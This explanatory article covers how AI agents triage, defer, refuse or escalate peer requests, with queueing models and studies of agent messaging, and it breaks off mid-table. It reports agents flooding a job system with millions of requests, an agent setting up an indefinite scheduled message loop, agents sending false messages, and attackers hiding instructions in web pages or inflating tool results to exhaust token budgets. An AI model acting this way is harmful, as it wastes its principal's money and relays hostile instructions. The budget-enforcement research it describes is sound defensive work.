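# How an AI agent should triage, refuse or push back on requests from peer agents

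## Requests between agents and the possible replies

A language model is a program that takes in text and generates text in response. An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a task. In an example from *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot can write a travel plan, while an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotels. A tool here is any program the model can call, such as a web browser or a code runner. The model writes a message to the tool, the surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there until it ends its turn.

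Organisations now put several agents on one piece of work. *Building effective human-agent teams* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a group of agents that maintain a codebase together. They sort feedback, plan, write code, review changes and report status, while people set the goals and check the output. Agents in such a team ask one another for reviews, answers, files and actions that only one of them has the access rights to perform. The agent that asks is the requester, and the agent that receives the request is the recipient. The recipient has to decide what to do with the request. Part of this is triage, which means deciding which requests to handle now, later or not at all.

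Two technical limits affect the decision. Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and every token takes computing time and money. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, and it has to hold the agent's instructions, earlier reasoning, tool results and any messages from other agents. *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, treats the window as working memory and warns that reasoning gets worse well before the window is full, because clutter obscures the decisions that govern the current task. Long tasks produce a lot of text. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), one coding model averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a benchmark of software issues. When the history nears the limit, agent software commonly replaces the older part with a summary, which engineers call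 compaction.

### How a request reaches an agent

A shared task list is the most orderly way for agents to pass requests to each other. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can start a team with one lead and several teammates. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that the lead posts tasks, and a teammate that finishes its work takes the next unassigned task whose prerequisites are complete. A file lock stops two teammates from claiming the same task. Agents don't interrupt each other, because a task can stay on the list until one of them is free.

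A mailbox lets the sender choose when to contact the recipient. Each Claude Code teammate has one, any other teammate can write to it by name, and the software delivers new messages automatically. In August 2026, Anthropic added direct messages between independent sessions, which a user starts and steers separately (*Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026*, 2026). A busy session reads the message between tool calls, so a running tool can finish, and an idle session starts a new turn to handle it. The sample message in Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* says that a database migration has finished and that the receiving session can now safely update its branch.

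Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 45 agents a virtual machine each and one shared forum. They told the agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and asked them to review each other's findings. A forum post that asks for a review has no named recipient, so every agent that reads it must also work out whether it is the one that should answer.

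Requests can also pass between agents that work for different people or companies. Google released its Agent-to-Agent protocol in April 2025 to let agents communicate and collaborate, and Kong and colleagues imagine a traveller's agent negotiating with the agents of hotel and train companies.

### Peers, principals, supervisors and tools

An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and whose instructions bind it. A peer agent has no standing authority over the agent it sends messages to. Either could write "Review this first", so the wording alone does not show whether the message is an instruction from the principal or a request from a peer. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "instruction privilege" to mean the authority an instruction has because of the trust that the system or its designer places in its source.

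OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models' behaviour, ranks instructions by authority. Fixed root rules come first, followed by system messages, developers, users and finally guidelines that context can override. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. The ranking has no separate level for peer agents, but a peer's message has no authority if it arrives as a tool result or quoted text. Anthropic's Claude Code addresses messages between agents directly, telling the recipient that a message came from another session and not from the user. Such a message cannot approve a pending permission prompt, and the recipient is instructed never to change its permission settings because another session asked.

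One reason for this default is that a peer cannot pass on authority over the recipient that it does not have. The peer may also serve someone else. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) expect economies in which agents act for different people and organisations, with objectives that other agents do not know. Even a well-behaved peer can relay something harmful, for instance after reading a web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions. Tomašev and colleagues also worry about long chains of delegation, in which one agent hands work to a second and the second to a third. If each agent complies with anything that does not trigger a hard safety rule, a small misunderstanding or a harmful request passes through the whole chain.

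A request from an agent without authority can still give the recipient useful information. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides a message into an instruction component, the behaviour it asks for, and a data component, the content the model processes without acting on it. Suppose a coding agent writes, "My login fix is ready, please review it before the 17:00 release." The recipient learns that a fix exists and that a release may be close, and it can check both. Whether it should review the fix depends on what its principal has told it to do.

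Very often, the principal's instructions already cover a peer's request. A user who sets up an agent to review the team's code has, in effect, told it to accept review requests from the team. Under OpenAI's rules, a higher-level instruction can likewise give authority to text that would otherwise have none. The peer then chooses which review comes next, but the agent's obligation to do it comes from the user. That obligation extends only as far as the user's purpose, so a coder's right to request a review doesn't include having the reviewer delete someone else's branch.

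A supervising agent differs from a peer because the principal, or the designer of the system, has given it authority over other agents. In the set-up that *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) examines, a manager agent checks its workers' output and can return it to them for another attempt. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that two teams with identical communication links can still differ in who decides, and that designers should specify this for each class of decision. A reviewing agent can therefore make the final decision on whether a change is acceptable but be an ordinary peer in everything else. Supervised agents can sometimes refuse a request. For example, when the lead of a Claude Code team asks a teammate to shut down, the teammate can reject the request with an explanation.

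A tool has defined inputs and outputs and no task of its own that could fall behind. Some agents are almost like tools, such as a subagent that does one job and returns the result. Anthropic finds that current agents handle other agents better as subagents of this kind than as long-lived peers.

### What a request costs the recipient

A hypothetical team of seven agents serves one user. Six write code, and the seventh reviews their changes before they enter the shared codebase. Each review takes five minutes, so the reviewer can complete 12 an hour. The six coders together normally send it 9 requests an hour, which leaves 15 minutes unused. Before a deadline they send 15 an hour, three more than it can complete. None of the coders has authority over the reviewer.

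A reviewer uses tokens on each request, because it must read the message, the changed code and whatever that code touches, and then write a reply. Anthropic counts a delivered message towards the user's usage just like a prompt the user typed, and OpenAI lists even generating tokens among the side effects an agent should control, since it can use up the user's time and money. The requester does little of this work, since a one-line message can set off five minutes of reading. The imbalance matters most when the two agents have different principals, because one principal then pays for work done for the other's convenience.

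Time spent on a peer's request also delays the recipient's own task. If the user has asked the reviewer for a weekly summary of test coverage, the reviewer can write it in the 15 spare minutes it has on a normal day. Before a deadline, the reviewer has no spare time, and each review it accepts delays the summary by five minutes.

Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* that delivering a message takes few resources, but an agent's capacity to read messages is scarce because each one it reads displaces something already in its context window. In one of their simulations, an agent organised 20 meetings at once. When its limited memory dropped the oldest messages, 97% of its proposals repeated times that the invitees had already rejected, compared with about 11% when it had the whole history.

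The requests an agent has already handled can affect its work on later ones. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) gave three models up to 40 coding issues, or up to 20 phone-assistant tasks, in a single unbroken session, and compared the results with the same tasks in fresh sessions. All three models put in less effort in the unbroken session, producing 20 to 60% fewer output tokens. On the assistant tasks the drop began with the second task, so a full context window cannot explain it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two percentage points of their fresh-session average accuracy, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. Consistency fell more widely than accuracy. GPT-5.4's average on the coding issues barely changed, but the share of issues it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

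Some of the saved effort was harmless. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 opened fewer files because they already knew the codebase, and their accuracy held. Other savings risked errors. For example, one script stopped after 130 contacts, and the agent reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Froger and colleagues did not study requests from peers, but a series of coding issues in one repository resembles a series of code reviews. An agent reviewing its thirtieth change of the day could speed up because it knows the code or because it is skipping checks.

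A larger context window does not solve the problem. When Froger and colleagues raised the limit from 200,000 tokens to a million, every model became less accurate on the coding sequences. Harsher trimming can also hurt performance. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) attributes the decline over long tasks to the number of steps rather than the length of the context, and found that compressing the context made success fall faster as steps were added. Its tasks consisted of dependent steps, in which an early error can spoil everything after it, so the result may apply only partly to separate reviews. Still, neither experiment identified a window setting that would let an agent take on extra requests without performing worse.

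### The possible replies

The reviewing agent has more options than yes and no. The examples below are replies it could give to a coder.

| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Accept | "I am reviewing your change now." |
| Accept on conditions | "I will review it once the tests pass." |
| Defer | "Four changes are ahead of yours; I will start in 20 minutes." |
| Redirect | "The security agent reviews login code; please ask it." |
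| Question | "Your message names two branches. Which one do you mean?" |
| Refuse | "I will not approve a change that I have not read." |
| Escalate | "You want to skip the review, so I have asked the team lead to decide." |
| Ignore | (The reviewer sends nothing.) |

Pushback is a reply short of refusal that questions a request, sets a condition or proposes something else. A redirect is also pushback when it proposes a better way to get the work done. Escalation passes the decision to a supervising agent or a human with more authority. Refusal is an explicit reply that the recipient will not do what the requester asked. Agent protocols had messages for refusal long before language models existed. Ignoring a request is therefore not a refusal, and it leaves the requester unable to tell whether its message is waiting in a queue, was lost or was silently declined.

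Replies also vary in how much they disclose. Sreedhar and colleagues distinguish a bare yes or no, a yes with one condition, a yes with a limit drawn from private information, and full disclosure of that information. More detail helps the requester decide what to ask for next, but it can reveal information the recipient's principal would rather keep private.

Replies that save work also take effort. Anthropic observes that for agents, passing on context takes about as much effort as acting on it. If the reviewer could check a two-line fix faster than it could explain it to someone else, a redirect wastes effort, and so does a string of clarifying questions. In practice, agreeing too readily may be the greater risk. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow instructions and to please may tend not to challenge, modify or reject a request, whether it comes from a person or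 another agent.

### Capacity and permission

The right reply depends on two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the recipient has the capacity to do the work, meaning enough time, tokens and room in its context. The second is whether anyone should grant the request, given what the principals want and what harm could follow.

Whether a request is proper and whether the agent has time for it are separate questions. The reviewer can handle 12 requests an hour. When only 9 an hour are coming in, a coder asks it to mark a change as approved without reading it. The reviewer has time to do this but should refuse. An hour before the deadline, with 15 requests an hour coming in, another coder asks for an ordinary review. This request is proper, but the reviewer may have to defer it or send the coder elsewhere.

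An agent gives bad replies when it confuses whether a request is proper with whether it has time for it. If a reviewer agent answers an improper request with "too busy", the coder agent has good reason to send it again when the queue is short. If the reviewer declines an ordinary review as if a rule forbade it, the coder may abandon work that only had to wait an hour.

Claude Code distinguishes between limits and refusals when it handles messages between sessions on one machine. It queues at most 50 accepted messages for the recipient and limits how often one sender can write. When a message exceeds one of these limits, the software tells an interactive sender which limit applied and advises against resending right away. When the recipient's user has chosen to refuse messages from other sessions, the software tells the sender that the session is not accepting them and that it should neither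 wait nor resend. These checks depend on volume and settings. Other software can screen what a message contains, but the recipient usually still has to judge whether a particular review request is appropriate. That requires reading the request, which uses some of the capacity the recipient is trying to protect.

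## How requests overload an agent

An agent can keep its peers waiting even when it has enough capacity for all their requests. The reviewer in the seven-agent team can complete 12 reviews an hour and normally receives 9 requests. Some requests wait because they arrive unevenly. Three may come within a minute and none for the next twenty minutes, whereas at even intervals the reviewer would finish each review before the next request arrived. It cannot work ahead during a quiet spell because the changes it will review do not exist yet.

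### Waiting times near full capacity

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an estimate of the delay. Its simplest model has one server, in this case the reviewer. Requests arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average rate λ. Review times also vary at random around an average of five minutes (they follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and very long ones rare), so a busy reviewer completes μ = 12 an hour. The reviewer takes requests in order of arrival, and no coder gives up. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average time from sending a request to receiving the review is

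W = 1 / (μ − λ)

At 9 requests an hour, W is 1/(12 − 9) of an hour, or 20 minutes. The review takes 5 of those minutes, and the request waits for the other 15. If the coders send 11 requests an hour, 22% more, W triples to 1/(12 − 11), or one hour.

At 15 requests an hour, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by three an hour until the rush ends. After four hours the reviewer has about 12 more open requests than when the rush began, which is an hour's work. If the coders then go back to 9 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only three an hour, so the reviewer needs about four more hours to catch up.

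By Little's law, the average number of items in a stable system (L) equals their average arrival rate (λ) multiplied by the average time each one spends there (W), so L = λW. If 9 requests arrive each hour and each stays open for an average of a third of an hour, the reviewer should have 9 × 1/3 = 3 open requests on average. The queueing model gives the same answer. The reviewer is busy for λ/μ = 3/4 of the time, and the average number of open requests is (3/4) / (1 − 3/4) = 3.

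| Requests per hour | Average time to a finished review | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 9 | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 11 | 1 hour | 11 |
| 11.5 | 2 hours | 23 |
| 15 | No stable average | Grows by 3 an hour |

Little's law holds for almost any pattern of arrivals and any order of service, but the exact waiting times depend on the model's assumptions. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average time would still climb steeply near full capacity, from 12.5 minutes at 9 requests an hour to 32.5 minutes at 11. The model also assumes that coders keep sending requests however long the queue gets. Six coders that each waited for one review before requesting another could have at most six requests open. But a coder that moves on to its next change, or resends a request that nobody has answered, keeps adding to the queue.

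### Reading as part of the work

In the queueing model, a waiting request uses none of the server's capacity, but an agent has to read a message to find out what the sender wants, and the text then stays in the agent's context. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) calculate the cost of this retained text in *Persistent Billable State*. Each time the agent calls its model, the model processes the whole history again and the provider charges for it. If the agent starts with P tokens and every call adds another T, then N calls process N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2 input tokens in total.

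Suppose each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history an agent keeps. The agent processes 90,000 tokens of retained text over 10 calls and 380,000 over 20, so doubling the calls means processing about four times as much text. The bill usually rises more slowly, because many providers charge less for text they have recently processed. In tests with two providers, Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the full history raised the average cost of a session by 21 to 36%.

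Deleting the history saves tokens but can make the task fail. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded twice when the software deleted those results, compared with 10 and 11 times when it compressed them. The experiments used tool results, but a peer's message takes up context in the same way. New messages can also push old ones out of the context. In Sreedhar and colleagues' simulation, this led the meeting organiser to repeat proposals that others had already rejected.

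A message can also divert an agent from what it was about to do. *s³* (2026) trains teams of agents by reinforcement learning. In one of its tasks, each agent holds a number that the rest of the team needs. Early in training, 37 to 42% of the agents that received a teammate's notification during their first turn never sent a message of their own, compared with 11 to 13% of the others. The interrupted agents turned to their inboxes, and those that never sent anything guessed the numbers they were missing. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the interruption, since an agent that thinks for longer before acting is also more likely to receive a notification first. Further training removed the problem by making agents act sooner. The median first thought shrank from at least 700 words to 65, and every agent sent its number before a notification could arrive.

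Reading messages later avoids the interruption, but the information may then come too late. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on overlapping changes and could message each other, but they checked for messages mainly at the start and end of a turn. Across two kinds of task, recipients read about two thirds of all messages, and only 21 to 23% before making their first edit. Another 27 to 29% arrived after the recipient had finished. The paper attributes coordination failures mainly to bad timing, more than to any unwillingness to reply.

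A little extra reading can cause long delays when an agent is near its limit. Suppose each review brings the reviewer two more messages, perhaps a question about progress and a thank-you, and each takes 30 seconds to handle. A review now takes six minutes instead of five, so capacity falls from 12 an hour to 10. If 9 requests still arrive each hour, the average time to a finished review rises from 20 minutes to an hour.

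### Agents that act at the same moment

The queueing model assumes that requests arrive independently, which is doubtful when all the senders run the same AI model. Copies of a model tend to make similar choices in similar situations. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a game, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. Six coders that start together may finish together and send the reviewer six requests at once. If each review takes five minutes, the coders wait 17.5 minutes on average and the last one waits half an hour, even if the reviewer is idle for the rest of the hour.

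Anthropic saw far more requests when it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. Agents that had no other way to coordinate wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117. An agent that asks more often than its rivals is more likely to get the next free slot, but the advantage disappears if they all ask more often.

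That system could reject requests automatically. A recipient that has to read each request with a language model would fall behind at a tiny fraction of that request rate. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents agree on rules might prevent such rushes, though that would depend on the agents' instructions and how readily the model cooperates. It also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than its test agents did, because they will have different histories and will not all run Claude.

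*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that compared agents' decisions with random choice. In each round, three or four agents each decided whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. They could not communicate, but they saw how many had asked in recent rounds. Over 43 runs, requests exceeded capacity 53.8% of the time with smaller models and 72.5% of the time with larger ones. If each agent had asked at random, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents, requests would have exceeded capacity about 26% of the time with three agents and one unit, and 31% with four agents and two units.

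Random choice does better because it makes agents less likely to all act at once. Agents that reason alike about the same history tend to make requests in the same rounds, which overloads the resource in some rounds and leaves it underused in others. The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak because the runs also differed in other settings, and all the models are now old. The evidence that the models overloaded the resource more than random choice did is stronger, since both groups did so by a wide margin.

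### Messages that nobody needs

Much of the traffic between agents contains no request. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents schedule meetings for a professor and his students. When GPT-5.4 ran both the professor's agent and a single student's agent, the two exchanged an average of 162 messages to arrange one meeting, a task that needs only a few. They usually booked the meeting and then kept thanking each other and acknowledging the thanks. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the professor's agent, the average fell to 19, so the number of messages depends heavily on the model. The agents had no instructions about how to communicate, and Chugh and colleagues think general guidelines might shorten these exchanges.

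By default, the agents tried to answer every message, and a conversation between two agents that always reply has no natural end. When the professor's agent had to find a time for five teaching assistants, using a group channel cut the average number of messages from 237 to 10 when all the agents used GPT-5.4, and from 204 to 46 when Claude Opus 4.8 was used in one role. The success rate rose from 50% to 60% in the GPT-5.4 teams but fell from 90% to 80% in the mixed teams. Agents in the group channel often wrote at the same time, and one professor's agent kept asking for dates that an assistant had already sent.

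Agents with nothing to do can also create work for those that are busy. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of up to five agents 20 small programming tasks. The software assigned tasks in advance to some teams, and agents in the others chose their own. The self-organising teams sent more messages and had more rounds in which agents communicated without completing anything. Their median speedup over a single agent was 0.88, meaning they were slower, compared with 1.36 for the teams with assigned tasks. Message counts also rose with team size. One reason is that the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of agents. Seven agents that all write to one another form 21 pairs, but only six if one of them coordinates and the others write only to it.

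In one run with Gemini 3 Flash, 45% of replies were wasted messages. An idle agent repeatedly announced that it was idle, offered to take over a colleague's tasks and congratulated the colleague on each one it finished. In another run, an agent reported in 13 consecutive rounds, in identical words, that it was blocked. Mieczkowski and colleagues chose these runs as examples of inefficiency, so 45% is not a typical rate. Their software also prompted every agent for a reply in every round, so even idle agents had occasion to write. Teams that wake their agents on a timer may well get similar messages.

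Useful messages don't guarantee a better result either. In *CooperBench* (2026), which tests agents that write code together, agents used up to 20% of their steps to communicate. Their messages reduced conflicts between their edits but did not raise the success rate. Many messages were repetitive or false, and many questions went unanswered. In the later study of shared codebases, the Claude Opus 4.8 agents mostly wrote relevant messages but had trouble with timing. Newer models may therefore send less noise but still fail to get the right message to a peer in time.

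Agents can also keep a conversation going long after it has lost its purpose. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email, a chat server and control of their own machines. One researcher, who owned neither agent, told two of them to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents designed a protocol for coordinating, and one of them set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

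The loop was deliberate, and three earlier attempts to start one had failed to produce an endless conversation. It used only 7,000 tokens a day or fewer, but neither agent had a rule for stopping, so a faster exchange or a longer history could have used far more. It can also be hard for an agent to withdraw. In another case from the same study, an agent announced more than a dozen times after a dispute with a researcher that it was done responding, but it had no way to mute a sender and replied again whenever someone new addressed it.

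### The effect of interruptions on a team

Counting messages does not show whether they were worth sending. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) measured both in a game where agents collect resources and build tools. Some resources require several agents to act together. The agents had limited time, so writing, reading and replanning left less of it for playing. They either worked independently, followed a leader, or took turns discussing their plans before acting. An agent that received a message while carrying out a plan had to stop and reconsider. The table shows averages over five runs for independent agents and for teams with a leader.

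| Team | Score, independent | Score, with a leader | Messages, with a leader | Interruptions, with a leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × GPT-5.4 | 809.0 | 266.8 | 36.8 | 19.4 |
| 6 × GPT-5.4 | 691.4 | 230.4 | 58.0 | 35.8 |
| 3 × GPT-5.4-mini | 146.8 | 39.4 | 88.4 | 34.6 |
| 6 × GPT-5.4-mini | 86.8 | 141.8 | 127.4 | 61.4 |
| 3 × Llama 4 Scout | 30.4 | 24.0 | 50.4 | 13.6 |
| 6 × Llama 4 Scout | 32.6 | 50.8 | 115.2 | 43.2 |

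The strongest model, GPT-5.4, lost about two thirds of its score under a leader. It did even worse when agents discussed plans in turn, scoring 181.6 with three agents and 34.6 with six. Yang and colleagues explain that its independent plans were already good, so coordination added delay without much benefit. The weaker models gained from a leader, but only in teams of six. Scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 406 for the three independent GPT-5.4 agents, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

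Lost time explains part of the drop. Three GPT-5.4 agents completed about 100 steps of the game when they worked independently and 68 under a leader. Their score per step also fell, from 8.2 to 4.0. The delay may have caused some of that fall too, because the most valuable resources require tools that agents have to build first, and a team that runs out of time early misses them. The rest could come from poor assignments or from plans that agents abandoned halfway. The experiment compares whole ways of organising a team, so it cannot measure the effect of a single interruption.

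### Why requests concentrate on a few agents

A team with plenty of capacity overall can still overload one member. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which a lead agent divides a programming task among workers. When all the agents had a tool for writing to one another, most messages went to the lead. In teams running GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models in the main experiments, 84% of messages went to the lead and 4% passed between workers, or about 14 messages to the lead per task and fewer than one among all the workers.

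The extra communication did not improve the results. Teams running Sol and the mid-sized model, Terra, scored about the same with and without the messaging tool, and teams running the weakest model, Luna, scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower with it. Most messages were status reports to a lead that would receive each worker's result anyway. The design encouraged this, since workers saw only their own part of the task and the lead was responsible for the whole. But the meeting schedulers behaved similarly. Although the teaching assistants' agents could have written to one another directly, in the one-to-one channels they always went through the professor's agent.

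People in organisations face a similar imbalance. *Collaborative Overload* (Cross, Rebele and Grant, 2016) drew on data from more than 300 organisations and found that 3 to 5% of employees usually provided 20 to 35% of value-adding collaborations. Employees who become known as capable and willing to help get more requests, which bring them into more projects and make them better known. It also reported that the time managers and employees spent on collaborative activities had grown by 50% or more over two decades. *Collaboration Overload Is Sinking Productivity* (Cross, Benson and colleagues) later put email, messages, calls and video meetings at 85% or more of most people's working week, with a further rise during the Covid-19 pandemic.

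*Reclaiming your Day* (Cross, Heen and Zehner, 2017) describes efficient collaborators who win back 18 to 24% of the time they spend on collaboration. These figures come from workplace observations, not controlled experiments, and cannot predict how much time an agent would save. But the cycle in which good help attracts more requests could easily appear among agents if they use a record of past answers to choose whom to ask. Access rights can also concentrate requests on one agent, whatever its reputation, because every coder must ask it if no other agent may approve changes.

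The World Economic Forum's *Is teamwork slowing you down?* (2016) reports from the same research that people whose colleagues need their information but not their time are much more satisfied with their careers than people whose time and energy are in demand. Career satisfaction does not apply to the reviewer agent, but sharing information does take less of its time than handling each request separately. It can write down the team's coding rules once for all six coders to read, while each new review takes another five minutes.

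Agents have no direct equivalent of the exhaustion and resignations that make overload so harmful for people, although the models in the *No Reset* experiments put less effort into tasks late in a long session. An operator can also copy an agent within minutes to share the work. Under the assumptions of the earlier queueing model, two identical reviewers sharing one queue would handle the 15 requests an hour that arrive before a deadline with an average time of about eight minutes, while a single reviewer would fall further behind every hour.

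Copying an agent works best when the requests are independent. A second reviewer uses more tokens, has to read the codebase and may apply different standards. In one of Mieczkowski and colleagues' teams, three agents claimed the same task at once, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places while another planned to use three. Copies can also increase the load on whoever combines their work. Samway and colleagues found that going beyond four workers to write or test code brought almost no further improvement, partly because extra coders split the program into more files for the lead to integrate. Under Amdahl's law, if half of a task has to happen in sequence, adding copies can at most double its speed. When one lead has to decide on every change, more coders make the lead's queue longer.

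### Deliberate flooding

An attacker can overload an agent by feeding it text that makes it process far more than its task requires, at its owner's expense. Asking the agent to be careful is a weak defence, because the agent under attack would have to enforce its own limits. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that enforces them in trusted software, which every model and tool call must pass through. Each part of a task gets a single fixed token budget, and retrying or renaming the work does not renew it. An interrupted task can draw on a separate, finite reserve. Without an attack, agents running one of the two models tested succeeded on 76% of tasks with or without the defence, and used almost the same number of tokens. Under the heaviest attack with oversized tool results, the defence cut token use by 76.9% and lowered the success rate by three percentage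 points. Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against a similar set of limits, on prompt size, context growth, repeated calls and total spending, and the limits stopped all of them. Both teams attacked agents through tool results, so their figures may not hold for messages from peers, though limits on total tokens would apply to those as well. Strict budgets can also cut off legitimate work. In Chen and colleagues' most severe test of repeatedly adding text to the context, protected agents completed 43% of their tasks and unprotected ones 57%.

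## Choosing which messages to read

A token budget caps how much an agent reads but doesn't determine which messages it reads. According to Sreedhar and colleagues, current agent software mostly leaves that choice to the sender, an approach they call push. When a coder writes to a reviewer, for example, the text enters the reviewer's context at the next opportunity, whatever it contains. Their alternative, pull, keeps messages in an inbox outside the context until the recipient's own rules select them. A shared task list already works much like pull, because agents look at it when they are free.

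### An inbox as a set of rules

Sreedhar and colleagues describe an inbox by four choices: what to read, what to keep, what a sender pays for priority and what a reply may disclose. At each step the agent has a queue Q of waiting messages and a context K. A reading rule R selects the messages A that the model will see, and a memory rule M decides what stays in the context afterwards:

A = R(Q), with at most b messages in A

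K′ = M(K ∪ A), with at most C tokens in K′

Suppose ten messages are waiting for the reviewer and b is 4. The reviewer reads four and leaves six in the inbox, where they take up no context. If the four new messages push the context past C tokens, the memory rule drops something, which could be an old message or one the reviewer has just read. Before the reviewer reads any messages, ordinary software can discard some by sender or category without calling the model.

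Push is the special case in which the agent reads messages in order of arrival, forgets the oldest first and charges nothing. In the other cases, the agent charges a refundable stake, a deposit that moves a message up the queue. The experiments cover too few kinds of reply to show how much a reply should disclose.

### What to keep

The meeting organiser that kept proposing rejected times followed a bad memory rule, forgetting the oldest messages first. Each of its meetings had five invitees. After two rounds of replies, the researchers picked an unfinished meeting at random and had the agent propose new times for it. With 20 meetings and no extra memory, 97% of proposals repeated rejected times under the oldest-first rule, compared with 80% when the agent kept whole conversations and dropped the least recently active ones, and 58% when the model chose which conversations to keep.

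An agent that forgets its oldest messages first is left with fragments of many conversations. When organising a meeting, it may still have an invitee's second reply but not the first, which ruled out Tuesday morning, so it suggests Tuesday morning again. When the agent had the whole conversation it needed, it did as well as if it had received exactly the right messages.

These memory limits were only 375 to 1,500 tokens, while current agents often have windows more than a hundred times larger. An agent with 20 real meetings might therefore fit all of them in its window. However, keeping every reply took 10.5 times as many tokens per decision as retrieving the one relevant conversation. The exact error rates also depend on the prompt. In an earlier version, an agent with the full history did worse than one with perfect retrieval, but the gap disappeared when Sreedhar and colleagues corrected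 the instructions.

The best memory rule depends on the agent's role. In a second test, the agent was an invitee that had to answer up to 20 invitations while keeping its earlier promises. Even with every earlier reply in its context, it offered an hour it had already promised to someone else in 60 to 69% of cases. Keeping whole conversations helped little because its promises were scattered across all of them. A short list of the hours it had promised for each open meeting cut the error rate to 28% at 20 invitations. Similarly, if the reviewer has told several coders when it will start on their changes, a running list of those times would probably help it more than the original messages.

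### Which messages to open

To compare reading rules, Sreedhar and colleagues gave an agent 32 new messages, one of which mattered, and let it read 4, 8 or 16 of them. "Closest match" ranks messages by how similar their text is to the recipient's published interests. When the agent chooses, it first sees one line about each message. The table shows how often the agent opened the right message when the requests called for a yes or no, and how many tokens each decision took. Each figure comes from 100 cases, so small differences mean little.

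| Reading rule | 4 reads | 8 reads | 16 reads | Tokens, 4 reads | Tokens, 16 reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 9% | 21% | 53% | 500 | 753 |
| Messages with a stake first | 39% | 92% | 100% | 434 | 371 |
| Closest match | 49% | 53% | 81% | 410 | 598 |
| Agent chooses | 77% | 79% | 96% | 1,177 | 1,341 |

The results for stakes match what we would expect if the agent chose at random among the messages that carried a stake. The right message and eight competitors carried one, so an agent that reads four of these nine should find the right message 4/9 of the time (44%), and an agent that reads eight should find it 8/9 of the time (89%). The stake therefore narrowed the search from 32 messages to nine but didn't help the agent choose among those nine.

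Letting the agent choose worked best when it could read only four messages, but it used 1,177 tokens, while an agent that read all 32 messages used 740. Both answered correctly 93% of the time. The messages were so short that inspecting a line of each used more tokens than reading them in full. Choosing should save tokens when the full request is much longer than its summary, as in a code review, where a one-line message may refer to thousands of tokens of changed code.

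In another version, where the messages were offers with prices, the agent applied its private budget only when writing its reply, not when choosing what to read. With four reads, it opened 96% of the wanted offers it could afford and 96% of the ones it could not. An instruction such as "skip anything above this price" might help, though the researchers did not test one.

Reading less can also protect accuracy. Adding 32 messages to the context reduced GPT-5.4-mini's share of correct answers from 93% to 77%, while larger models showed no comparable loss. Selecting eight messages recovered much of that loss with less than half the tokens. Selective reading therefore mostly saves tokens for large models, while for small models it also improves accuracy.

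### Crowded networks and forwarded requests

The largest simulations had 1,000 to 16,000 agents. In each, 24 agents shared a private interest, and a requester had to find ten of them before its request expired. Unwanted messages flooded every inbox, and agents that read in order of arrival never reached the genuine request. When agents gave priority to messages that carried a stake, the requester found about 60% of the agents it needed at every simulation size, provided it had a directory or matching service to identify whom to contact. It found all ten in roughly half of the simulated societies.

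Sreedhar and colleagues deliberately chose enough traffic to produce the zero for arrival order, so that result is not a discovery. The steady 60% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they kept the traffic per agent comparable as the society grew, and agents that saw identical information shared one answer from the model. A run with 16,000 agents needed only 6 to 23 model calls, so one mistake could affect a whole group of agents at once. The experiment does support the narrower point that finding the right agent is useless if that agent never opens the message. Even when a matching service identified exactly whom to ask, not a single group formed if the recipients read in order of arrival.

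Losses multiply when a request has to pass through several agents. The researchers studied this on a contact network of 1,005 members, taken from real email data. In a direct search, the requester itself wrote to the best matches. In a forwarded search, it wrote to four contacts, each of which could pass the request to two more, for up to five steps. Some agents read staked messages first, and the rest read messages in order of arrival. The results below are relative to a network in which every agent read staked messages first.

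| Agents that read staked messages first | Found by direct search | Found by forwarded search |
|---|---|---|
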